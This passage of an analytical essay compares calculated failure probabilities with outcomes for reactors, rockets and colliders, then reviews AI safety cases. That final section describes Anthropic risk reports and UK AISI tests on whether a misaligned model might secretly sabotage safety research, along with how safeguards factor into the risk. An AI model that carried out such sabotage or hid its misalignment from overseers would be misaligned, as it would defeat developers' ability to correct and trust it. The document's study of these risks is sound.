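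As estimates of argument error, the error rates for papers and spreadsheets are too high, because most errors probably don't change the conclusion, and the retraction rate is too low, because many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. Engineering records are more relevant, and the error rates in them seem higher. Three of the nine vendors in the 1987 radio test predicted less than an eighth of the observed failure rate, and the NRC's models had left out 30% of the significant near misses in a recent decade. For a new engineered system, a 0.1% probability of argument error therefore looks too low, and 10% is easy to defend.

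Ord and colleagues improve on a single guess about whether an argument is sound by splitting it into its theory, model and calculations, and multiplying the chances that each is adequate. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory but a poor model. They ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Long arguments also have more places for errors. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in New York used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of one type of disaster was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

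The probability of failure if the argument is wrong is harder to estimate. For a collider, Ord and colleagues say few would dispute that very little is known about it. One reasonable estimate is what an informed person would have believed without the argument, which for a reactor can be based on past accidents. Westinghouse claims 0.5 core damage accidents per million reactor-years for its AP1000, while the worldwide record is about 330. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and that the AP1000 is no safer than past reactors, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 330, or about 33 per million, which is 67 times the claimed rate. With a 1% chance of error, it is about eight times the claimed rate.

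A second argument can reduce the chance of error if it doesn't depend on the first. The main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a million. But arguments can have common-cause failures, just as pumps can. If 5% of the errors affected all three arguments, perhaps through a shared assumption about physics, that chance would rise to about 1 in 2,000.

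### Does the formula inflate every small risk?

Allowing for possible errors raises a tiny risk estimate on average, unless q is also tiny, because a correction can lower a probability of 2 in a billion by at most 2 in a billion but can raise it by far more. Some corrections do lower the estimate. Five years after Brookhaven's collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected limit was 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original. Brookhaven shows that a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is wrong.

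A more serious worry is that the formula could justify banning almost anything. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so multiplying a small chance of error by an enormous loss might seem to forbid dropping one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this problem "Pascal's mugging" and replies that it doesn't arise for AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues answer that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. In the formula, q is negligible for the pencil because the belief that pencils are harmless never depended on a safety argument.

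They also concede that people can predict some probabilities below 1 in a million, such as lottery odds. Those odds are reliable because the draw is simple and millions of tickets test the calculation, which makes e very small. The formula therefore makes little difference where a claim has been heavily tested or where there was no prior reason to expect harm. It matters most for a new system of a type that has failed before.

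The formula is weakest when someone picks both new inputs without evidence, because their product then determines the answer. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, q (the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong) would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it is too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the final word. That is a fair reason to ask for more analysis, but not evidence that q is higher than 0.15%.

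They accept that their own argument could also be wrong. If there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate for the 1 in a billion claim would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 10 million, which is still 100 times the claimed figure.

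## How quickly does the gap close with experience?

If designers underestimate a failure rate because they missed some faults, the true rate should fall towards their estimate as people use the system and engineers fix what goes wrong. Engineers call this reliability growth. It is usually fast at first, because common faults show up early, and then slows as the remaining faults take longer to appear.

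### Duane's power law

In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted the average time between failures of aircraft equipment and other machines against their total running time, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lay close to a straight line, which means that the failure rate follows a power law. NIST's *NHPP power law*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the formula:

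failure rate = αt^(−β)

Here t is the total running time so far, α is the failure rate at t = 1, and β is the growth slope. If β is 0, the rate never changes. If β is 0.5, the rate halves each time t quadruples.

NIST's *Duane plots* works through a 1,500-hour test with eight failures. The average time between failures rose from 33 hours at the first failure to 87 at the fourth and 187 at the eighth, which gives a slope (β) of 0.437. The final average understates how reliable the equipment had become, because it includes the early hours, when failures were more frequent. Dividing it by 1 − β corrects for this and gives 333 hours (1,500/(8 × 0.563)). A gap ratio calculated from a system's whole record has the same problem, because with slopes between 0.3 and 0.6 the failure rate over the whole record is 1.4 to 2.5 times the current rate.

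According to NIST, nearly all improvement tests have slopes in that range. A slope of 0.3 indicates a minimally effective test, and 0.6 is close to the best that engineers have achieved. The difference has a large effect on how much experience a given fall requires:

| Growth slope | Fall in failure rate after 10 times the experience | Experience needed for a fivefold fall | Experience needed for a twelvefold fall |
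|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0-fold | 214 times the starting amount | 4,000 times |
| 0.45 | 2.8-fold | 36 times | 250 times |
| 0.6 | 4.0-fold | 15 times | 63 times |

The largest falls in failure rate were twelvefold in Duane's data and sixfold in the US Army's later data. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of two in each case to better technology, by analogy with the Shuttle. That leaves factors of about 6 and 3 for faults that nobody had recognised at the start. These estimates come from the largest falls, so a typical system would improve less.

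### Four rocket programmes

For rockets, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a different curve, in which the probability of failure on flight n is p₀e^(−0.018n). The starting value p₀ was 72% for the Soviet Soyuz family, 43% for Atlas, 36% for Delta and 13% for the Shuttle, but the same exponent fitted all four. Each flight lowers the risk by about 1.8%, so it halves in about 40 flights and falls to a fifth in about 90.

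They explain the common rate by a policy that all four programmes shared, which was to remove each unexpected fault as soon as its cause became clear. This can't be the whole explanation, because if engineers learned mainly by fixing what had failed, Soyuz should have improved much faster per flight than the Shuttle. On the fitted curves, the Soyuz family would have had about 20 failures to learn from before its risk halved, and the Shuttle about four. NASA actually lost only one Shuttle in the first 94 flights.

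Four programmes is also a small sample, and three of them began between 1957 and 1960. The Shuttle's curve comes from NASA's retrospective model rather than a count of failures. In that model, the risk did not fall over the first 25 flights, then dropped by about 40% when NASA redesigned the vehicle after Challenger. A smooth decline of 1.8% per flight describes this pattern poorly, although it is close to the average decline over the whole programme, about 1.5% per flight.

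The curves apply only to the period when unrecognised risks dominated. Risks engineers already knew about fell more slowly, halving in about 115 flights for the Shuttle and 770 for the Soyuz family. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that NASA worked harder on known risks because the Shuttle carried people. The 40-flight figure is therefore a rough guide only to a rocket's first hundred or so flights.

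### The Falcon 9 forecast

Few people have published a forecast of reliability growth that others could check later. In *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, Everett and Dezfuli (2016) estimated how soon the rocket would meet a NASA requirement that the chance of losing a crew during ascent be no more than 1 in 1,000. They used the flight record because they regarded a figure from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as "scant evidence" of the true risk.

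When Everett and Dezfuli made their estimate, Falcon 9 had flown successfully 18 times and failed on its 19th flight. The curve that best fit that record alone showed the rocket becoming slightly less reliable. Everett and Dezfuli had found growth slopes of 0.41 to 0.50 for the Shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV, so they combined Falcon 9's record with a prior assumption that its slope was most likely about 0.45. Their average estimate of the chance of failure was 6.2% for the next flight and 5% for the 40th.

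A crew can survive a failed launch if the escape system works, which they assumed would happen 85% of the time. The rocket could then fail on no more than about 0.7% of flights and still meet the requirement. They estimated a 6% chance that it would be this reliable by its 40th flight. Even with no further failures, their average estimate of the failure rate would not fall to about 0.7% until flight 129.

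By 30 November 2026 Falcon 9 had flown 707 times, not counting the larger Falcon Heavy. Only one of the 688 flights after the 19th had failed, in 2024. Another rocket exploded on the launch pad in 2016, before a planned engine test. One failure in 688 flights is a rate of 0.15%. At that rate, and with the same escape system, about 1 ascent in 4,600 would lose its crew.

The average forecast was far too pessimistic. A power-law curve that passes through 5% at flight 40 with a slope of 0.45 implies about 15 failures in those 688 flights. That gives a gap ratio of about 0.07, or 0.13 if the explosion on the pad counts.

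The forecast that Falcon 9 was unlikely to be safe enough within 40 flights may still have been right. None of flights 20 to 40 failed, but by the rule of three, this shows only that the failure rate was probably below 14%, which is 20 times the 0.7% target. Even the 688 flights give a 95% interval that reaches 0.8%, slightly above the target.

### What has to happen after a failure

A system becomes more reliable with use only if people correct the causes of its failures. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) lists the necessary steps: engineers discover a way the system fails, report it to the designers, find the root cause, and get a correction approved and installed. It distinguishes a fix, which changes how the system is designed, made or used, from a repair, which replaces a broken part with an identical one and leaves the failure rate unchanged.

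After Falcon 9's failure in 2015, SpaceX traced the probable cause to a steel strut that broke at a fifth of its rated load. The company tested thousands of similar struts and found several that failed well below their rating. It then stopped using that type of strut, decided to test each replacement individually, and added checks on other suppliers' parts. The Therac-25's maker, by contrast, had only guessed at the cause when it changed its machine, and the overdoses continued.

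Fixes rarely eliminate a fault completely, even when engineers have diagnosed it correctly. Suppose engineers fix the faults responsible for 90% of a system's failures, and each fix prevents 70% of the failures its fault would have caused. Together the fixes prevent 63% of all failures, so the failure rate can fall by a factor of 2.7 at most, however long testing continues. Reducing it by a factor of 12 would require preventing 92% of failures.

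Fixes can also add new faults. The Department of Defense warns that saving fixes for the end of a test makes them less effective, because nobody then tests whether they work or what else they changed. When engineers stop making improvements, the power law no longer applies, and NIST assumes the failure rate stays at its last value.

### When a design change restarts the record

All of this assumes that the system stays much the same apart from the fixes. The FAA, which licenses American launches, has to decide when a rocket has changed so much that its earlier flights are no longer good evidence. FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance for launch companies, says that past flights may count for less, or not at all, after changes such as these:

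- a new or significantly upgraded stage, including a change in its size, structure, propulsion or control system;
- a design change that significantly increases performance;
- a significant change in the materials of safety-critical parts, such as heat shielding;
- a new developer;
- a new combination of stages and guidance that the company has flown before, but never together.

Earlier flights should normally keep their full weight after smaller changes, such as a new joint design or a refined guidance program. The same applies after a company fixes the cause of an accident, although it may give the earlier flights less weight if it has enough evidence that the fix works. The FAA announced the draft in *Probability of Failure* (2025) and invited comments until 24 September 2025.

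The weights run from 0, for a vehicle that is not at all similar, to 1, for an equivalent one. If an old version flew 1,000 times without a failure and its flights have a weight of 0.2, they count as 200 flights. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is then 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Someone has to choose the weight, and a company that wants credit for more flights has a reason to describe its changes as minor.

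The FAA cites the upgrade from Falcon 9's first version to its second as an example of a significant change. The 19 flights in the 2016 forecast included flights of both versions, counted at full weight. SpaceX had retired both versions by the time the forecast appeared. Excluding their flights would have left almost no data for the forecast. The current version, introduced in 2018, has failed once in 651 flights.

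### When the risk rises again

A seemingly minor change can undo years of reliability growth, as it did with the Shuttle. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive. Far more debris then struck the Orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues describe a hindsight model in which this increased the total risk by about 80%. Under the FAA's draft, such a change would reduce the weight given to earlier flights only if somebody had recognised the foam as safety-critical.

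Counting losses could not have revealed the increase in risk early enough. If the risk rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 56 per flight, the expected number of losses over the next 20 flights would rise only from 0.2 to 0.36. The debris strikes were a much earlier warning. After foam destroyed Columbia in 2003, NASA's improvements cut the risk by about 35%, but it was still about 17% higher than before the foam change.

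### Short-lived systems and severe failures

Frequent replacement can prevent a system from becoming reliable. A hypothetical rocket that fails on 40% of flights when new, and whose risk halves every 40 flights, would have a 5% risk after 120 flights. If the company instead introduced an entirely new design every 40 flights, the risk would return to 40% each time and average about 29%.

Real replacements seldom start from nothing. Delta's designers started from Thor, and SpaceX flew three versions of Falcon 9 in the first 56 flights with only one in-flight failure. For a technology that developers replace every few months, such as an AI model, the speed at which the gap closes depends on how much use each version gets and how much of the old design carries over. Millions of users can find common faults within days. But suppose each version has one new fault that causes a failure about once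 in ten years across all its users. If the company replaces the version after six months, the fault has only a 5% chance of appearing first. The next version brings another such fault, so these failures continue at the same rate indefinitely.

Learning from failures is also unacceptable when each failure is a disaster. The FAA notes that developers who take a "fail fast, fail forward" approach have more failures on their first flights than those who try to remove weaknesses beforehand. This approach can be reasonable when the cargo is replaceable. Falcon 9 launched satellites and supplies more than 77 times before it first carried astronauts in 2020, so its early failures killed nobody.

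Benjamin and colleagues note that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 or so reactor-years worldwide. The next 11,000 had only one such accident, at Fukushima, which suggests that the accident rate fell fivefold. But even if the rate had never changed, there would have been a 17% chance of at least two of the three accidents happening in the first 4,000 reactor-years.

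A single severe accident can teach engineers about more than its own cause. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners improved control-room instruments, which helps operators in many kinds of accident. After Columbia, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and these inspections could also reveal damage from small meteoroids. If a failure must not happen even once, engineers have to learn from tests, near misses and milder failures, which help only if they reveal the same causes that would lead to the disaster.

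## What corrections do engineers and regulators already apply?

Engineers and regulators have to decide whether a new rocket or reactor is safe enough to use before it has matured, so they have adopted several ways to handle its calculated failure probability. NASA's guidance is to multiply the probability by a factor. The FAA relies instead on the record of similar rockets, and Cross and Vesely's method averages the calculated probability with the failure rate from that record. Some safety standards set a lower limit on the failure probability that can be claimed, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses each plant's own estimate without correcting it.

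### Multiplying the calculated risk

Projects routinely reserve margins for cost, schedule and mass. Benjamin and colleagues point out that space, reactor and nuclear weapons programmes have traditionally not required a margin for the probability of an accident. They suggest one based mainly on the early flights of the Shuttle and three other rocket families. NASA (2014) included the guidelines behind this margin in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*.

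The margin ratio is the risk missed by a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) divided by the risk it calculates. The total risk is the calculated risk multiplied by one plus this ratio, so a ratio of 4 means the total is five times the calculated figure.

| Margin ratio | Total factor | Conditions | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that its risk has levelled off | All four rocket families after 125 flights |
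| About 1 | 2 | Mild time pressure at most, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | 3 | Moderate time pressure or more, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management, no significantly new technology | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, had the post-Columbia improvements been in place |
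| About 4 | 5 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | 10 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz family, first 75 flights |

"New technology" here includes new combinations of existing parts, designs scaled up beyond anyone's experience, and parts so tightly linked that a problem in one spreads to others. As published, the condition for the Atlas row is that the design involves new technology, but the wording suggests that a "not" is missing. With the "not" restored, Atlas would be a poor example for its row, because Benjamin and colleagues elsewhere describe it as a design developed from scratch.

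To use the table, a project starts from the highest total risk it will accept on the first flight. If that is 1 in 100 and the margin ratio is 4, the calculated risk has to be 1 in 500 or lower.

Multiplying assumes that the missing risk rises and falls with the calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by arguing that many safety improvements also protect against accidents nobody has listed. They accept that the assumption fails when engineers fix only one scenario. Suppose a rocket has a calculated risk of 1 in 500 and a missing risk four times as large, for a total of 1 in 100. If its designers eliminate a scenario that made up half of the calculated risk, multiplying by five gives a new total of 1 in 200. But the missing risk hasn't changed, so the true total is about 1 in 111.

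Benjamin and colleagues do not mean the guidelines to be prescriptive, and they recommend using other data and methods where appropriate. The factors apply only if the calculated risk comes from a full-scope PRA and is consistent with results for similar systems that have a long operating history. An analysis that knowingly leaves out important risks doesn't qualify. Most of the data come from spaceflight.

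The restriction to full PRAs matters. Two early estimates of the Shuttle's risk were not full PRAs, and no single factor could have corrected both. Multiplying Wiggins's estimate of 1 in 1,000 by 5 gives 1 in 200, still far below the hindsight estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight, while the same correction raises Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 to 1 in 7, which is above the hindsight estimate.

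Benjamin and colleagues do not test the factors on rockets outside the data used to derive them. But they note that margin ratios of 1 to 4 are consistent with reliability growth in commercial and military systems, which gives some independent support for the values in the middle of the table.

In its report for 2014, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel also called for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the limit for the Space Launch System and Orion, the rocket and capsule that NASA was developing for crewed exploration. FYI's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2014 Report* (2015) gives the panel's reasoning that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) describes a mature design, so the risk on early flights "could be significantly higher than the calculated or 'advertised' risk".

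A margin helps only if the limit stays fixed. According to Federal News Network, the panel reported two years in a row that NASA's maximum acceptable probability of losing a crew had grown over time. If an agency raises its limit whenever the calculated risk rises, it can keep reporting a margin while the crew's actual risk increases.

### Replacing the calculation with flight history

The FAA needs to know how likely a rocket is to fail so that it can estimate the danger to the public from debris, explosions and toxic gas. For a vehicle or stage with fewer than two flights, its rule requires the estimate to account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Under draft guidance the FAA announced in August 2025, a company may still use a probabilistic risk assessment, but only if it shows that its overall analysis is consistent with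 the flight history.

In October 2000 the FAA had proposed a much simpler method, which would have assigned every rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15, and then used the rocket's own record. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) describes this as a "rigid method" and replaces it with a more flexible one.

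Fixed numbers can be too low for one rocket and too high for another. The proposal implies about five failures in a rocket's first 19 flights, but Atlas had ten and Falcon 9 had one.

The 2005 guide bases its estimates on the developer's experience. Between 1980 and 2002, companies and agencies that had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts with new rockets, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. The guide uses the upper end of a 60% confidence interval rather than these averages, giving about 86% for newcomers and 40% for experienced developers. The FAA can then adjust the figure for the particular company.

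Once a rocket has flown twice, the guide bases the estimate on that rocket's own record and uses the middle of the interval. The estimated probability of failure is 28% for the third flight after two successes, and 9% for the ninth flight after eight. The guide also allows a simple Bayesian method, which adds two imaginary flights, one of them a failure, to the real record. For a rocket with eight successes, this method gives 10%.

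In the 2025 draft, FAA is less willing to discard the record of similar rockets after a new rocket's first two flights, because the new rocket's own record is still short. FAA prefers to combine the two records, and to drop the one for similar rockets only when the new rocket has flown enough to show that its failure rate is clearly different. FAA also wants companies to test whether the groups they choose differ statistically. In its example, new operators had 19 failures in 67 early flights, divided into three groups. One group failed in 10 of 14 flights, which distinguishes it from the other two. Those failed in 4 of 27 and 5 of 26, rates too close to justify separate estimates.

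These estimates are meant to err on the side of caution, so they are not pure predictions, and the same rocket can get different estimates at different launch sites. In the draft's example, about half of a two-stage rocket's failures are expected to occur in each stage, with an uncertainty of ten percentage points. People near the Vandenberg base in California are more exposed during the first stage, so an analyst there should assume that 60% of failures happen in that stage. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, the second stage matters more, so the analyst should assume that only 40% happen in the first.

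Under the draft, a company should also re-examine its method if fewer than 1 / (1.5 × p) flights separate its last two failures, where p is the predicted failure probability. For a predicted probability of 8%, the cut-off is 8.3 flights.

This check is a useful prompt for review, but it is a weak test of the prediction. Even if 8% is exactly right, there is a 49% chance that the next failure will come within eight flights of the last one. If the true rate is 16%, the chance rises only to 75%. The check also detects only predictions that are too optimistic, so it would not have flagged the Falcon 9 forecast described earlier.

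Two outside teams reviewed a draft of the 2005 guide, one from the Futron Corporation and the University of Maryland and the other from the University of Michigan. Both considered the approach technically valid given how little data there was. The first team found that parts of it fell short of classical statistical rigour, but thought the lack of data made full rigour impossible. The reviewers judged the reasoning and the data behind it, and the guide does not compare its estimates with later launches.

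### Blending history with the calculation

Cross and Vesely also start from flight history, but they still use the PRA. They counted the first two flights of new American rockets between 1980 and 2017, including only rockets whose developers already had at least five successful launches. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10, with a 90% confidence interval from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

That is much lower than the 5 in 18 in the FAA's guide, although both describe experienced developers. The FAA's count is worldwide. Cross and Vesely also count a rocket as new if it is an existing model with a different engine, upper stage or set of boosters. Such a rocket has much less that can surprise its designers. An analyst who uses a historical failure rate instead of a calculated one still has to choose which record to use, and here that choice changes the estimate by a factor of nearly three.

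Cross and Vesely then assign each of the 15 failures to a type of part to account for a rocket's complexity. Their example is an imaginary two-stage rocket with three first-stage engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines. The last two columns give the chance that parts of each type cause a failure on the first flight.

| Part | Failures on early flights | Number on the new rocket | No credit | With credit for proven parts |
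|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (flight electronics and software) | 2 in 151 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 in 203 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Solid boosters | 1 in 161 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 in 148 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Stage separation | 3 in 220 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Separation of the nose fairing | 3 in 149 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Steering of the engines' thrust | 1 in 512 | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
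| Whole rocket | 15 in 151 | – | 13.4% | 9.0% |

The totals come from multiplying the chances that each type of part works and subtracting the result from 1. This rocket's 13.4% chance of failure is above the 10% average because it has more engines than most.

The last column includes credit for the developer's assurance programme, its work to find and correct faults before launch. Cross and Vesely treat good assurance as equivalent to a number of completed flights. In the example, the boosters and upper-stage engines get credit for five flights because they have flown on other rockets and engineers have fixed the faults that showed up there. The first-stage engines are new, so they get no credit. The credit lowers the rocket's estimated failure probability by about a third, to 1 in 11.

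The final step brings in the PRA. For each part, the blended probability is

p = (1 − f)p₀ + f·pₑ

Here p₀ is the PRA's estimate, pₑ is the early-flight estimate without credit, and f is the share of the early risk that remains after credit. The PRA's estimate has no effect for a completely new part, where f is 1, and is the only estimate that counts for a mature part, where f is 0.

For each upper-stage engine, pₑ is 2.03%, and credit for five flights reduces f to 0.12. Cross and Vesely give no value for p₀, so suppose a PRA estimate of 1 in 1,000. The blended probability is then 0.88 × 0.001 + 0.12 × 0.0203, or about 0.0033 (1 in 300). If the PRA estimate were a thousand times lower, at 1 in a million, the blended probability would fall only to about 1 in 410.

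The formula has the same structure as the one Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments, with f replacing the probability that the argument is wrong and pₑ replacing the probability of failure if it is wrong. For rockets, pₑ has the advantage of coming from real launches, but f still depends on someone's judgement of how much credit the assurance programme deserves.

The method's inputs are also uncertain. One failure among 161 solid boosters is consistent with a true rate between about 0.02% and 3.4%. Cross and Vesely consider a rocket mature after about ten flights, when failures start to look random, and estimate that its failure probability has fallen to 1 in 75 by then. Benjamin and colleagues require 125 flights before they drop the margin. Cross and Vesely also warn that a rocket with new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

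They do not compare their estimates with any later launches. The 10% average and the figures for each part come from the same 15 failures, so their agreement can't show that the method works.

### Capping the claim

Under the FAA's draft, a rocket's predicted failure probability should not normally be below its observed failure rate. This limit doesn't help with a system that has never failed. Some safety standards deal with this problem by setting a claim limit, which is the lowest failure probability that anyone may claim for a type of system, even if the calculation gives a lower one.

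IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, limits how low a failure rate a developer can claim for a single system. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, the claimed probability of a dangerous failure cannot be below 1 in 100,000 per demand. For one that works continuously, the limit is 1 in a billion per hour. IEC 61511, the related standard for chemical plants and similar sites, is much stricter about ordinary control systems not designed to a safety standard. A company can claim that such a system reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most.

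Nuclear standards and regulators limit how low a failure probability engineers can claim for software and for redundant systems. IEC 61226 suggests a limit of about 1 in 10,000 per demand for a single system that relies on software, even if its developers followed the strictest standards. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally accepts no claim below 1 in 100,000 per demand for a redundant system, because one cause might disable all its parts. The regulator judges this to be the best figure that data and analysis can support for a simple system. For a complex or novel one, it may allow only 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

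The limits per demand are close to what testing can show. Directly supporting a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 realistic tests without a failure, by the rule of three. The hourly limit in IEC 61508 is far beyond what testing can show, and it rules out only the most extreme claims.

A cap works best when a calculation multiplies several small probabilities. In the earlier example of safeguards with a shared cause of failure, assuming that they failed independently made the calculated probability too low by a factor of 50 for two safeguards and 50,000 for three. The British limit would replace both results with 1 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of only 5.

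However, a cap does not exclude a bad claim that is above the limit. The Therac-25's fault tree gave 4 in a billion for "Computer selects wrong mode". If that figure was per hour, it would have been acceptable under the hourly limit in IEC 61508, which did not exist at the time. If it was per treatment, the limit of 1 in 100,000 per demand would have ruled it out.

Caps also affect how engineers design a plant. If a plant's protection must fail less than once in 10 million demands, a cap of 1 in 100,000 means that one system cannot be enough, however reliable its designers think it is. Engineers have to add a different kind of safeguard and show that it would not fail for the same reasons.

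No one seems to have published a test of whether claim limits have made predictions more accurate. Such a test would be difficult because protection systems face so few real demands. A reactor shutdown system that acts once a year would have to run for 300,000 years to support a claim at the British limit.

### Using the estimate as it stands

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not multiply a plant's estimated core damage frequency by a correction factor or replace it with the worldwide accident rate, mainly because it considers plants too different to pool. Siu and colleagues also argue that a probabilistic risk assessment should be realistic, because its users need to know which risks are largest, and that caution belongs in the decision that follows. They quote the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, which warned in 1991 that if analysts build caution into the estimate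 and regulators then add more, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered".

To be cautious at that later stage, the NRC considers traditional engineering analysis and the views of expert panels alongside PRA. Inspections and monitoring check that the PRA's assumptions still hold. When the NRC compares an estimate with a guideline, it uses the mean, which is usually well above the most likely value when the uncertainty is large.

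Many NRC decisions also depend on the difference between two estimates. When a plant's owner asks to keep a pump out of service for longer, for example, the NRC looks at how much this would raise the core damage frequency. Suppose the PRA gives 50 per million reactor-years before the change and 51 after it. If the PRA has missed accidents that add 150 to both figures, the true frequencies are 200 and 201, and the increase is still 1. Multiplying both estimates by 4 would correct the first figure but give an increase of 4.

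This works only if the change doesn't affect the accidents that the PRA missed. If the pump would also have been needed in some of those, the true increase is larger than 1. The argument also doesn't help determine whether the plant is safe enough, because that depends on the total.

The NRC updates its models instead of applying a general correction. Analysts developed detailed fire models after the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry. A French study later found that the risk during shutdown or at low power could be comparable to the risk at full power, and the NRC then commissioned studies of two American plants in those conditions. Each update corrects a specific omission, but only after an accident or another study has revealed it.

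The NRC has checked parts of its PRAs more thoroughly than anyone has checked the other four practices. Its researchers compared PRA estimates with operating experience for individual components and five types of safety system. The estimates were generally consistent with experience for the components and for four of the system types, and there was too little experience to judge the fifth. These checks support the NRC's failure rates for equipment, but they cannot show whether a PRA has left out an accident that would damage the core. Analysts use near misses to test the total estimated risk of core damage, but their analysis of those near misses depends partly on the same models.

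## What do AI safety cases claim, and how have AI predictions compared with outcomes?

Reactor builders publish a core damage frequency that others can later check. In the best-documented AI safety cases of 2025 and 2026, developers instead rate the risk of catastrophe in words such as "low" or "very low". AI researchers have made numerical forecasts and compared them with outcomes, but those forecasts concern milder failures, such as a chatbot inventing facts.

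### Claims in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early example in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, might contribute to a later catastrophe through its own actions, for example by secretly spoiling research meant to make its successors safe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), first issued that February, also covers the danger from AI that automates research and development (R&D).

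The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment risk grade from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, summarises the other grades.

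| Date | Who made the claim, and about what | Harm | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic, its models of summer 2025 | Catastrophe through a model's own misaligned actions | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Catastrophe through automated R&D | Very low |
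| April 2026 | AISI, four models | Sabotage of safety research | No confirmed case in tests |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Misalignment | "Very low" |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Low" |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, the same models | Catastrophe through automated R&D | "Low" |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, the same models | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Raised, but no higher than "low" |

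None of these claims is a probability, so nobody can calculate a gap ratio for them. Readers also can't tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The grades are easy to mix up. Anthropic (2026) first printed the grade for Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card, the document that describes a new model, then corrected it to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the new risk report raised the grade to "low".

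The claims about R&D rest on the argument that the models lack a capability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February grade, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. This type of claim gets harder to defend as models improve. By August, models scored so high on Anthropic's best R&D tests that the results could no longer show how much the models had improved. The blog post describes the August grade of "low" as unchanged but held with less conviction, although METR's account gives the February grade as "very low".

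### How Anthropic's argument is built

For misalignment, the August report has a structure much like a probabilistic risk assessment. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. Each part is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

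This formula would be a PRA if its factors had numerical values, but Anthropic mostly grades them in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the formula is true by definition but sees no way to measure its factors.

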